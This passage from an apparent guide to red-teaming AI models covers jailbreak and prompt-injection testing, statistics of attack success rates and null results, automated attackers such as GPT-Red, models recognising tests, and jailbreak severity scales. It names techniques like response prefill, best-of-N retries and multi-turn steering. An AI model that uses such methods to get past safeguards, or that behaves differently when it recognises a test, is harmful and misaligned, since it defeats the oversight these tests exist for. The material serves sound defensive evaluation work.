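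Finally, the tester can give the same task to weaker tools, such as a search engine or an older model that anyone can download. If they produce the same answer in about the same time, the attack adds little to what people can already do. In a much larger version of this check by UK AISI, non-experts who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A rapid test is too short for such a trial, but it can include an hour with a search engine. That search would probably turn up plenty of advice on padding insurance claims but none of the customers' account details.

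### Why success rates often can't be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack success rates, such as the insurer's and another company's, is often unsound. A rate is usually the share of requests that an attacker managed to get answered, and studies differ in how many tries they allow for each request.

Two hypothetical models each receive the same 100 prohibited requests. Model X always answers ten of them and never answers the other 90. Model Y has a 10% chance of answering any given request on each try.

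| Model | Expected rate, one try per request | Expected rate, up to 20 tries per request |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 10% |
| Y | 10% | 88% |

The 88% is the chance that at least one of 20 independent tries succeeds, or 1 − 0.9²⁰. Two honest teams could therefore publish different figures for Model Y, 10% from one try and 88% from 20. A reader couldn't convert one figure into the other, because the two models have the same success rate after one try but different rates after 20.

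Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published study of a Llama 2 model in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new method got 392 tries at each request, while the established one was scored on a single answer. Even a request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

They also sent unmodified requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. An earlier study that tried each request only once had reported 31% for the same model and requests. The studies used different judges, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the number of tries probably explains most of the gap. Most of the elaborate jailbreaks in the earlier study had scored below 60% on that model. This is a good reason to give the baseline as many tries as the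 attacks.

Judges can distort a comparison even when the number of tries is the same. On average, the reported rate is

reported rate = (true rate × share of real successes the judge catches) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures it wrongly flags)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge caught 76% of successes and wrongly flagged 16% of failures on the first system, but caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% on the second. The second system looks less safe only because the judge's error rates differ between the two systems.

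Current figures need the same care. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. In November 2026 it listed 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon on requests about chemical weapons. Both figures come from the same benchmark, so readers can reasonably compare them. But the 1.4% doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed with repeated attempts. If attempts are independent, the share of requests broken within 50 attempts could be anywhere from 1.4% to about 51%, depending on whether the model resembles X or Y.

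Gray Swan's figures should not be compared with those from the study of Anthropic's models, in which the most successful class of attack, an automated search that keeps revising its attacks, worked on 8.8% of requests to Fable 5.1. The same study also reported more than 3,200 confirmed harmful answers across three models, which sounds far more alarming than 8.8%.

As Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge, none of this affects a test meant to show that a weakness exists. The insurer can act on a confirmed leak without a success rate, but it will need one to tell whether a repair has helped. For that comparison, it should keep the requests, the number of tries, the settings and the judge the same, and check the judge's accuracy before and after the repair.

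### Hours to a universal jailbreak

Safeguards can also be described by how long they take to break. UK AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak that gets a model to comply at a high rate. Its December 2025 report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second took more than seven hours.

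The UK government's press release for the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The arithmetic is right, but it rests on one test of each system. The experts used an already public weakness against the first system but had to invent a new attack for the second. Part of the increase may therefore reflect the fact that a ready-made attack existed only for the first system.

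Jailbreak times also vary widely between systems and subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, Davies (2025), who works on these tests at UK AISI, said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies attributes improvements in resistance mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, not to smarter models. UK AISI's data support this, since in a public competition a model's score on a standard test of ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack.

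Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". It measures how much work one skilled team does before it finds its first strong attack. The figure is useful because a company that raises it from minutes to hours has deterred casual attackers. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did to develop a similar attack.

The time it takes to discover a jailbreak is only a partial measure of how difficult an attack is. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, the next person may need only minutes, as with the one FAR.AI reused on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Counting hours also leaves out the money spent on queries and the accounts an attacker might lose to monitoring. And as UK AISI notes, a model's compliance doesn't show that its answers are accurate or that a novice could use them.

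The report covers models released up to October 2025, so the seven-hour figure is already old. Expert hours may also be becoming less informative. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does most of the searching, the money or number of queries an attack requires may be a better measure. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four models by how much an attacker would have to spend.

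### People and automated attackers

The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from a public website of hacking puzzles. Most of the challenges involved getting a language model to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Successful manual attacks were about 5.2 times faster at the median than successful automated ones.

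Selection bias affects both figures, as Mulla and colleagues acknowledge. People saved automation for harder puzzles because easy ones were quicker to solve by hand, which explains much of the difference in speed. The users who automated were probably also more skilled or more persistent, which would inflate their success rate. Only about 5% of the attempts at a challenge involved automation, and the researchers had to infer which ones from patterns in the logs.

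Mulla and colleagues recommend a hybrid in which people find promising ideas and software tries the variations. This is plausible, but their data don't show that it works best. Users who combined manual and automated methods succeeded 63.1% of the time, while those who used only automation succeeded 76.9%. Perhaps people switched methods when they were stuck, which would make the hybrid look worse than it is.

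All of them work at Dreadnode, a company that sells automated red teaming. Its follow-up, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), describes an AI agent that picks attacks, runs them and writes up the results after a person explains the goal in ordinary language. In about three hours, the agent made 7,727 attempts at 68 goals against Meta's Llama Scout, with an attack success rate of about 85%.

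Dheekonda and colleagues claim in their paper's subtitle to cut the work "from weeks to hours", but they did not have a human team do the same job for comparison. They say a full assessment would take days. A person also needs to review the agent's scores. The agent gave the maximum score of 1.0 to both a working ransomware program and a job advertisement in gendered language, because the score measures whether the attack achieved its goal, not how much harm could follow.

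In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda said that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new kinds of attack. The agent also sometimes refuses to run a legitimate test because the model behind it mistakes the request for a real attack. For the Llama Scout test, the team avoided this by using a more permissive model as both attacker and judge.

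Elsewhere, the evidence for automation has become much stronger. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues considered human red-teamers the most effective attackers, and people in their competition of more than 500 participants broke every scenario. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) reported that a model trained specifically to attack other models did better than human red-teamers. On a set of prompt-injection scenarios, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for humans. It also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real machine to cut a price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

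This suggests that a well-trained automated attacker can now beat most people at prompt injection, at least when the goal is clear and a computer can check whether the attack worked. But few testers have one. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing as some of its largest post-training runs, and it keeps the model in-house. OpenAI reports that only about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeds against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red generated, so this is much weaker evidence of how well the model resists attackers who think differently, which is one reason to keep people involved. NIST makes a similar case for human competitions, since real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and adapt them to their target.

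A sensible way to divide the insurer's five days would be to have a tool send the known attacks overnight and the tester work on the invoice during the day. The tool can try thousands of wordings, but someone who knows the business is more likely to think of hiding the instruction in a repair estimate or a doctor's letter, and to recognise which of the resulting emails would harm a customer.

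## What it means when a short test finds nothing

Suppose the insurer's tester uploads 300 doctored documents during the five days, and the assistant never emails a customer's data to a stranger. Leaks could still happen, and the insurer can calculate how often they could occur without the tester seeing one. The calculation is simple, but it relies on assumptions that real attackers tend to break.

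### What 300 clean tries can rule out

Let p be the chance that one try causes a leak. Assume that p is the same for every try and that no try affects another. The chance that a single try passes without a leak is 1 − p, and the chance that all n tries do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A leak that happens on average once in 1,000 tries has a 26% chance of appearing at least once in 300 tries and a 95% chance in 3,000. The insurer's tester would probably miss it in 300 tries.

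The same formula gives an upper limit on p after a clean test. The usual limit is the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean tries | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million tries at that limit | Chance of catching a 0.1% failure |
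|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | Almost 100% |

After 300 tries without a failure, the true failure rate could be zero or 1%. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses if those uses were of the same kind as the tries. If customers upload a million documents and one in 1,000 is an attack, a 1% leak rate per attack means about ten leaks. For a pilot with a few hundred customers, the insurer might reasonably accept that.

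The tries also have to be different from one another. If the tester used ten wordings 30 times each, and each wording either always works or never does, the insurer really has ten results. The upper limit is then 26%. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026), in *AVISE*, describe an automated jailbreak test with 25 cases and recommend running such tests several times. Twenty-five clean cases would leave a failure rate of up to 11%. Running the same cases ten times would reveal more about those 25 attacks but little about a 26th. (All nine models they tested were vulnerable to some degree, so they had no clean result to interpret.)

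A null result is also weaker if the judge misses successful attacks. If the judge catches only three-quarters of them, the upper limit on the attack success rate after 300 tries rises from 1% to about 1.3%.

### Attackers are not a random sample

The bigger problem is that the formula assumes the tester's tries are a random sample of future attacks. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the Chinese model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. A tester who sent 300 such requests would have had about a 41% chance of seeing no failures, and could then have reported an upper limit of 1%. That limit would have been correct for direct requests, but the model complied with up to 99.4% of harmful requests when Struppek and colleagues used response prefill with the same short opening every time.

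Attackers also share what they find. A failure that happens once in 100,000 tries stops being rare once somebody publishes the prompt that causes it. According to *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk for FAR.AI, attacks from one large competition also worked on other models between 15% and 50% of the time. A prompt injection developed against another company's assistant could therefore harm the insurer.

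Attackers also retry. The same competition, which ran for a month in spring 2025, drew nearly 2,000 participants and 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, according to The Decoder. Only about 3.4% of the attacks succeeded (just over 62,000), but every model failed at least some of the time.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured the effect of persistence by sending models the same harmful requests repeatedly with small random changes. With 10,000 versions of each request, they got answers to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share grew predictably with the number of attempts, so they could forecast the result of a larger test from a small one.

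Some developers now report success rates for several numbers of attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gave these figures for a set of prompt injection attacks:

| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The reported rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts because some targets are much harder than others. Attacks on the easy targets succeed early, so further attempts are mostly against the hard ones. Applying the formula to the first row would therefore have overestimated the danger at 100 attempts, though using the first row's rate unchanged would have underestimated it by a factor of 13.

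A test that elicits no harmful behaviour provides no successes to extrapolate from. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by estimating each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour, rather than only recording whether it did. This probability can be estimated by sampling many answers to the same query or, with less computation, by reading the model's log-probabilities for a particular harmful answer. A query that has produced only refusals may still have a one in 1,000 chance of producing the harmful behaviour.

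Jones and colleagues then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. They found that −log Q(n) follows a power law, so it shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the best query in 100 works once in 10,000 tries and the best in 1,000 works once in 1,000, so that −log Q(n) shrinks to three-quarters of its earlier value. If this continues, the best query in 10,000 will work about once in 180 tries, and the best in 100,000 about once in 49. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no failure.

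To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and in wider tests of the most dangerous query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

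A factor of ten either way is still a wide margin, and the forecast uses only the ten highest probabilities in the test, so a few unusual queries can shift it. Jones and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt and that their queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. A developer could reasonably use the method to forecast what a large number of users will stumble on, but it would be less useful for forecasting the success of a specialist who invents a new kind of attack.

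### Failures of kinds not yet seen

If a test does find failures, the repeats among them give some idea of how much it has missed. A tester can plot the number of distinct kinds of failure found against the total number of failures. This discovery curve rises steeply at first and flattens as most new failures repeat known kinds.

The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the slope by dividing the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the total number of failures. Suppose the insurer's overnight tool records 40 failures, eight of which are the only examples of their kind. Then about 8/40, or 20%, of further failures should be of new kinds.

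The reasoning is that we can treat each of the 40 failures in turn as the next one found, and check whether the other 39 include another of the same kind. Eight of them have no match, so each of those would have been a new kind of failure.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. With eight out of 40, the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 35%. The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts the failures, because someone who treats every wording as a separate kind will find many more kinds that appear only once. It also doesn't measure severity, so the missing 20% could be harmless oddities or include the leak of everyone's records.

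The curve of new findings over time misleads most when the attacks change. If testers keep returning to a trick that works, the curve flattens because they have stopped exploring, and it may rise again when another tester joins or the assistant gets a new tool. If the test finds nothing at all, an estimate based on the curve is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

### Turning a null result into a price

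In July 2026, FAR.AI published a leaderboard that describes a model's safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to break them. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encodings, mostly adapted from public sources. The building blocks can combine in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

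The harmful requests covered five areas, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it worked on fewer than half. They tried the remaining combinations on another 24 requests, and then on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area.

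| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Each of the first two costs is the amount the random search spent on the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search found none for the other two models, so Timm and colleagues used the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that work could still be as high as about three in 1,000. At that share, an attacker would try about 333 combinations on average before finding one that works. The cost is the number of combinations multiplied by the number of requests needed to test each one and the price of a request. After adjusting for near-duplicates,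 Timm and colleagues arrive at about $14,200.

If fewer combinations work, or none do, the attacker would have to spend more. Therefore, $14,200 is a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on the average cost for an attacker who searches this way with FAR.AI's tools. An attacker who is lucky or has a better method could spend less.

The $58 and $14,200 figures measure different things. Timm and colleagues also calculated what a careful attacker would spend to find and confirm one jailbreak in a particular area, which is closer to the method behind the $14,200 figure. This came to $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak. The ranking stays the same, and the gap is still large.

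The lower bound may be too high. It hardly changes if the attacker skips the cheap first screen and fully tests every combination, even though that screen cuts the typical estimate for Gemini from $3,300 to $393. The bound therefore seems to include the cost of full tests that an attacker could avoid by screening first.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says the $58 attack on Grok works in every area tested. The technical report doesn't support this, because it requires success in only one area and lists no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology. The announcement's $24 figure for cyber, Grok's weakest area, is also an average per jailbreak found.

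The AI judge is a more serious concern. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. If it missed the same share in the main test, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would have scored only about 69%, below the bar. Timm and colleagues reply that the misses don't change the comparison between models, which is plausible for Grok and Gemini. But the human-labelled sample contained no successful jailbreaks of Claude or GPT models, which are the ones with the null results, so the judge's miss rate for them is unknown.

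Timm and colleagues also deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they expect to work better against the strongest models. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. That estimate is probably a better guide to the models' strength than the dollar figure.

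FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, uses the same attacks more modestly. It says that no known or easily found combination of them should reliably get a model to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard calls only for defences that other developers already use, so a model that passes may still be insecure. A deployer choosing between models could still use the standard to rule some out, because a model that fails lacks protection its competitors have.

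Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, told WIRED that the results were not a "comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He is right that the count doesn't measure severity, and Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. But a test can reveal gaps without being comprehensive, and 18 universal jailbreaks from a random search are good evidence that Gemini's safeguards had them.

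### Other tests of the same companies' models

The null result for GPT-5.6 Sol looks less reassuring given that UK AISI got past GPT-5.6's safeguards before the model's launch. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. UK AISI's specialists worked on pre-release versions under an arrangement with OpenAI and could revise their attacks as they went, while FAR.AI sent fixed attacks to the released model through the same interface as any paying customer. OpenAI may have fixed some weaknesses between the two tests, and FAR.AI's attacks may have missed others.

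One test can also succeed where another fails because the two define success differently. In May 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They got detailed plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid in less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, say that the investigators got past the safeguards on all four. The investigators needed only one usable plan, whereas FAR.AI would have ignored any attack that worked on fewer than three-quarters of the requests in an area.

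The Next Web reports that Cisco's researchers drew information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. Their success rates ranged from 8% to 88% across 15 models. FAR.AI had left out this method and sent most attacks as a single message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up that did not depend on the model's reply.

A jailbreak that isn't universal can also matter. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. FAR.AI's count would have left out such a jailbreak.

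### Null results that did not last

A slightly larger test can find what a large one missed, as happened with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In a bug bounty programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months looking for a single jailbreak that would get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one.

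In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions of increasing difficulty. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

The first test could have been well run and still found no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, no successes in 3,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to about one per 1,000 hours. If the true rate was one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour test had about a 44% chance of finding none. The bug bounty also used a prototype that refused too many harmless questions, so the two groups probably did not face the same defences.

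Anthropic announced a successor in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes the system, which judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A filter that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. By the same arithmetic, this rules out a rate above about one such attack per 570 hours. This limit is weaker than the one from 2025, though the system may be stronger.

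Hours of human effort are also a poor guide to how well a system will resist automated attacks. A month later, UK AISI announced an automated technique called boundary point jailbreaking, and the only feedback it needs is whether a filter blocked each message. It broke defences including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. More hours from the same volunteers, however many, would not have reliably predicted that.

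Nasr and colleagues broke published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The original researchers could have run ten times as many fixed attacks and still reported attack success rates near zero, because fixed attacks don't test how a defence holds up against an attacker who adapts to it. Nasr's team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who presumably had good reason to want defences that worked.

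This history should affect how readers interpret the next null result. When Davies described UK AISI's work in 2025, its team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. Suppose a reader therefore starts out 95% sure that some universal jailbreak exists for a new model, and that a short test would find it 30% of the time. After the test finds nothing, the reader should still be about 93% sure:

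(0.95 × 0.70) / (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05) ≈ 0.93

If the test would find an existing jailbreak 90% of the time, the figure would fall to about 66%. Both the 30% and the 90% are guesses, and testers rarely have the data to estimate them better. One way to get that data is to plant known weaknesses in a copy of the system and count how many the testers find.

### When the model recognises the test

A test can also find nothing because the model behaved differently while it was being watched. This possibility weakened Apollo's evidence on GPT-6 Astra, and it can change the arithmetic substantially.

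Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and testers record 300 clean runs. If it recognised half of them as tests, only the other 150 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour in such runs doubles to 2%. If it recognised 95%, only 15 runs count, and the limit is about 18%. Testers can't be sure how many runs count, because a model may recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning.

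A more realistic test can reveal more with fewer runs. The insurer could insert its doctored documents into copies of real customer conversations, with the personal details changed, so that the test cases look like ordinary claims.

If a model recognizes a jailbreak test, that could distort the result in either direction. The model might refuse more firmly because the request looks like an attack, or comply because it treats the request as a harmless exercise. A successful prompt injection is easier to interpret. If the assistant emailed the data out, the insurer has a leak to fix, whether or not the model recognized the test.

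### Deciding when to stop

Before the test begins, the insurer should decide what failure rate would change its mind about switching on email, and choose the number of tries to match. If it could not accept a leak from more than one doctored document in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 varied tries without a leak. If the tester has time for only 300, the insurer should know in advance that even a perfect result won't show that the leak rate is low enough.

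Stopping at the first success is fine for showing that a weakness exists, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the attack works. If an attack works 10% of the time, dividing that one success by the number of tries gives an average estimate of about 26%, because lucky early successes pull the average up. The tester should run a fixed number of further tries and calculate the rate from those alone.

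Software can automate some of these decisions during a test. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that stops repeating a task when the range of plausible scores is narrow enough or when further runs no longer change that range much. If neither condition is met, the test runs to its planned end. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* explains the statistics, which combine information across tasks while allowing some to be harder than others.

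In trials on public tests of mathematics, science, writing and other abilities, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. A tester with a limited budget could use the saved runs to try new attacks.

However, these trials measured ability, and stopping early is riskier when testers are looking for rare failures. After 300 clean tries, another 100 would lower the upper limit on the failure rate only from 1% to 0.75%, so the result would look stable even if the system failed once in 1,000 tries. Optstop therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. UK AISI also suggests running it first on finished tests, or in a "shadow mode" that reports when it would have stopped but lets the test continue.

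No such tool can show whether the tester has tried the right kinds of attack. The discovery curve is more useful for judging this, provided that more than one person or method has contributed to it. If the insurer's overnight tool stops finding anything new, the tester should try a different type of attack before ending the test. If a second tester with different habits also finds nothing new in a day, stopping is much easier to justify.

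## Grading how serious a finding is

In their first three days, the insurer's testers got two attacks to work, the padded claim and the doctored invoice. Only the invoice gives attackers something they couldn't get from a search engine, and a report that just counted the attacks would hide that difference.

The two findings differ in severity, which is how much real-world harm a finding makes possible beyond what attackers can already do without it. To estimate risk from a severity grade, the insurer would also need to know who is likely to try the attack, how often, and whether anybody would notice in time to stop it.

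### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) groups jailbreaks by what they unlock. Anthropic wrote the post after a dispute over one jailbreak had taken its strongest public model offline for nearly three weeks. The categories depend on how Anthropic sets its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic tunes these filters to also block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. It calls this band of probably harmless requests the safety margin.

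- A minor jailbreak gets an answer from inside the safety margin and nothing worse. The model might point out a software flaw that many other tools can also find.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, such as writing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw).
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. In cybersecurity, one technique might work for exploits, ransomware and spyware alike.

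A wider safety margin makes the classifiers block more harmless requests, so testers can report more bypasses that do no harm. A cautious developer may therefore receive more jailbreak reports than a careless one. Anthropic made the margin for Claude Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

Anthropic considers narrow harmful jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity, because what an attacker can do with them is limited. One exception would be a technique that worked only once but could reveal an unknown flaw in software that millions of companies use.

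### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which uses four axes to grade jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is working on the scale with partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest cyber model for defensive work.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
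|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
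| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and prompting skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public, or as good as public |

The grader adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

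Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below, and Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit. This helps justify adding the scores, because adding points on a logarithmic scale amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. If every point on an axis stood for a tripling, for example, a jailbreak that scored one point higher on two axes would be nine times as serious. Multiplication also explains the rule about zero, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does no extra harm however many of them have it, which a plain sum would not reflect.

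The quality of the output also affects how serious a finding is. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs an expert to tell which, and so gains less capability.

Graders can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the output is dangerous enough on its own, nobody can fix the weakness soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open finding. The first would cover a narrow technique that loses points for breadth but exposes a critical flaw in widely used software. The rule prevents a developer from arguing a finished grade down, though a developer who does the scoring can still choose low numbers for each axis.

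To show how grades change over time, Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in popular logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have had a high capability gain. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner now detects the flaw. A CJS grade therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the grader used as a baseline.

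Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, had proposed a rating system. This system could succeed Anthropic's draft. Its criteria include capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the draft's four axes.

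### The axes proposed at CNAS

A few days before Anthropic outlined its scale, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had suggested a different set of axes for the US government to use. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes four:

- Universality: whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one domain, or for many across several domains.
- Depth: whether it works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task as an agent.
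- Unlocks: how dangerous the resulting content is, from material that is already available to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach.
- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it, from one sophisticated team to anyone who reads a published prompt.

Depth has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. It matters because an attacker who can keep a model working on an intrusion for hours gets much more than someone who gets one forbidden answer. The two can also take different amounts of effort. According to CNAS, UK AISI's testers jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, but needed days to extend the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

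CNAS also counts how many domains a jailbreak covers, so a technique that works for both cyberattacks and biological weapons would score higher than one limited to cyberattacks. Anthropic's scale would give the two techniques the same breadth score if they worked on the same hacking tasks.

Anthropic's draft separates how easily people can find out about a technique from how easily they can reproduce it, while CNAS combines the two under diffusion. The separation is useful because a secret technique may be trivial to use once known, and a published one may need hours of skilled prompting. Anthropic also explains how to turn the scores into one level, whereas CNAS leaves the axes separate. A single level is easier to act on in an emergency, but it can hide a disagreement about one axis that four separate ratings would show.

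### What software's scale measures

Both proposals resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. CloudSEK's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* lists severity bands from low (0.1 to 3.9) to critical (9.0 and above) and notes that many companies use them to set repair deadlines.

A CVSS base score stays constant over time. Dark Reading (2021) reported that Log4Shell received a 10.0, the highest possible score, and the base score remains 10.0 even though scanners can now detect the flaw. CVSS measures how severe a flaw is on a machine that still has it, while the CJS scale measures how much an attacker gains from a model that finds it. The same vulnerability can therefore rate 10.0 on CVSS and zero on the CJS scale.

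CVSS version 4.0 also relies less on simple addition. Its designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups, then had experts compare and rank the groups. Nobody could do that for jailbreaks yet with much confidence, because there are too few known cases of serious harm to compare.

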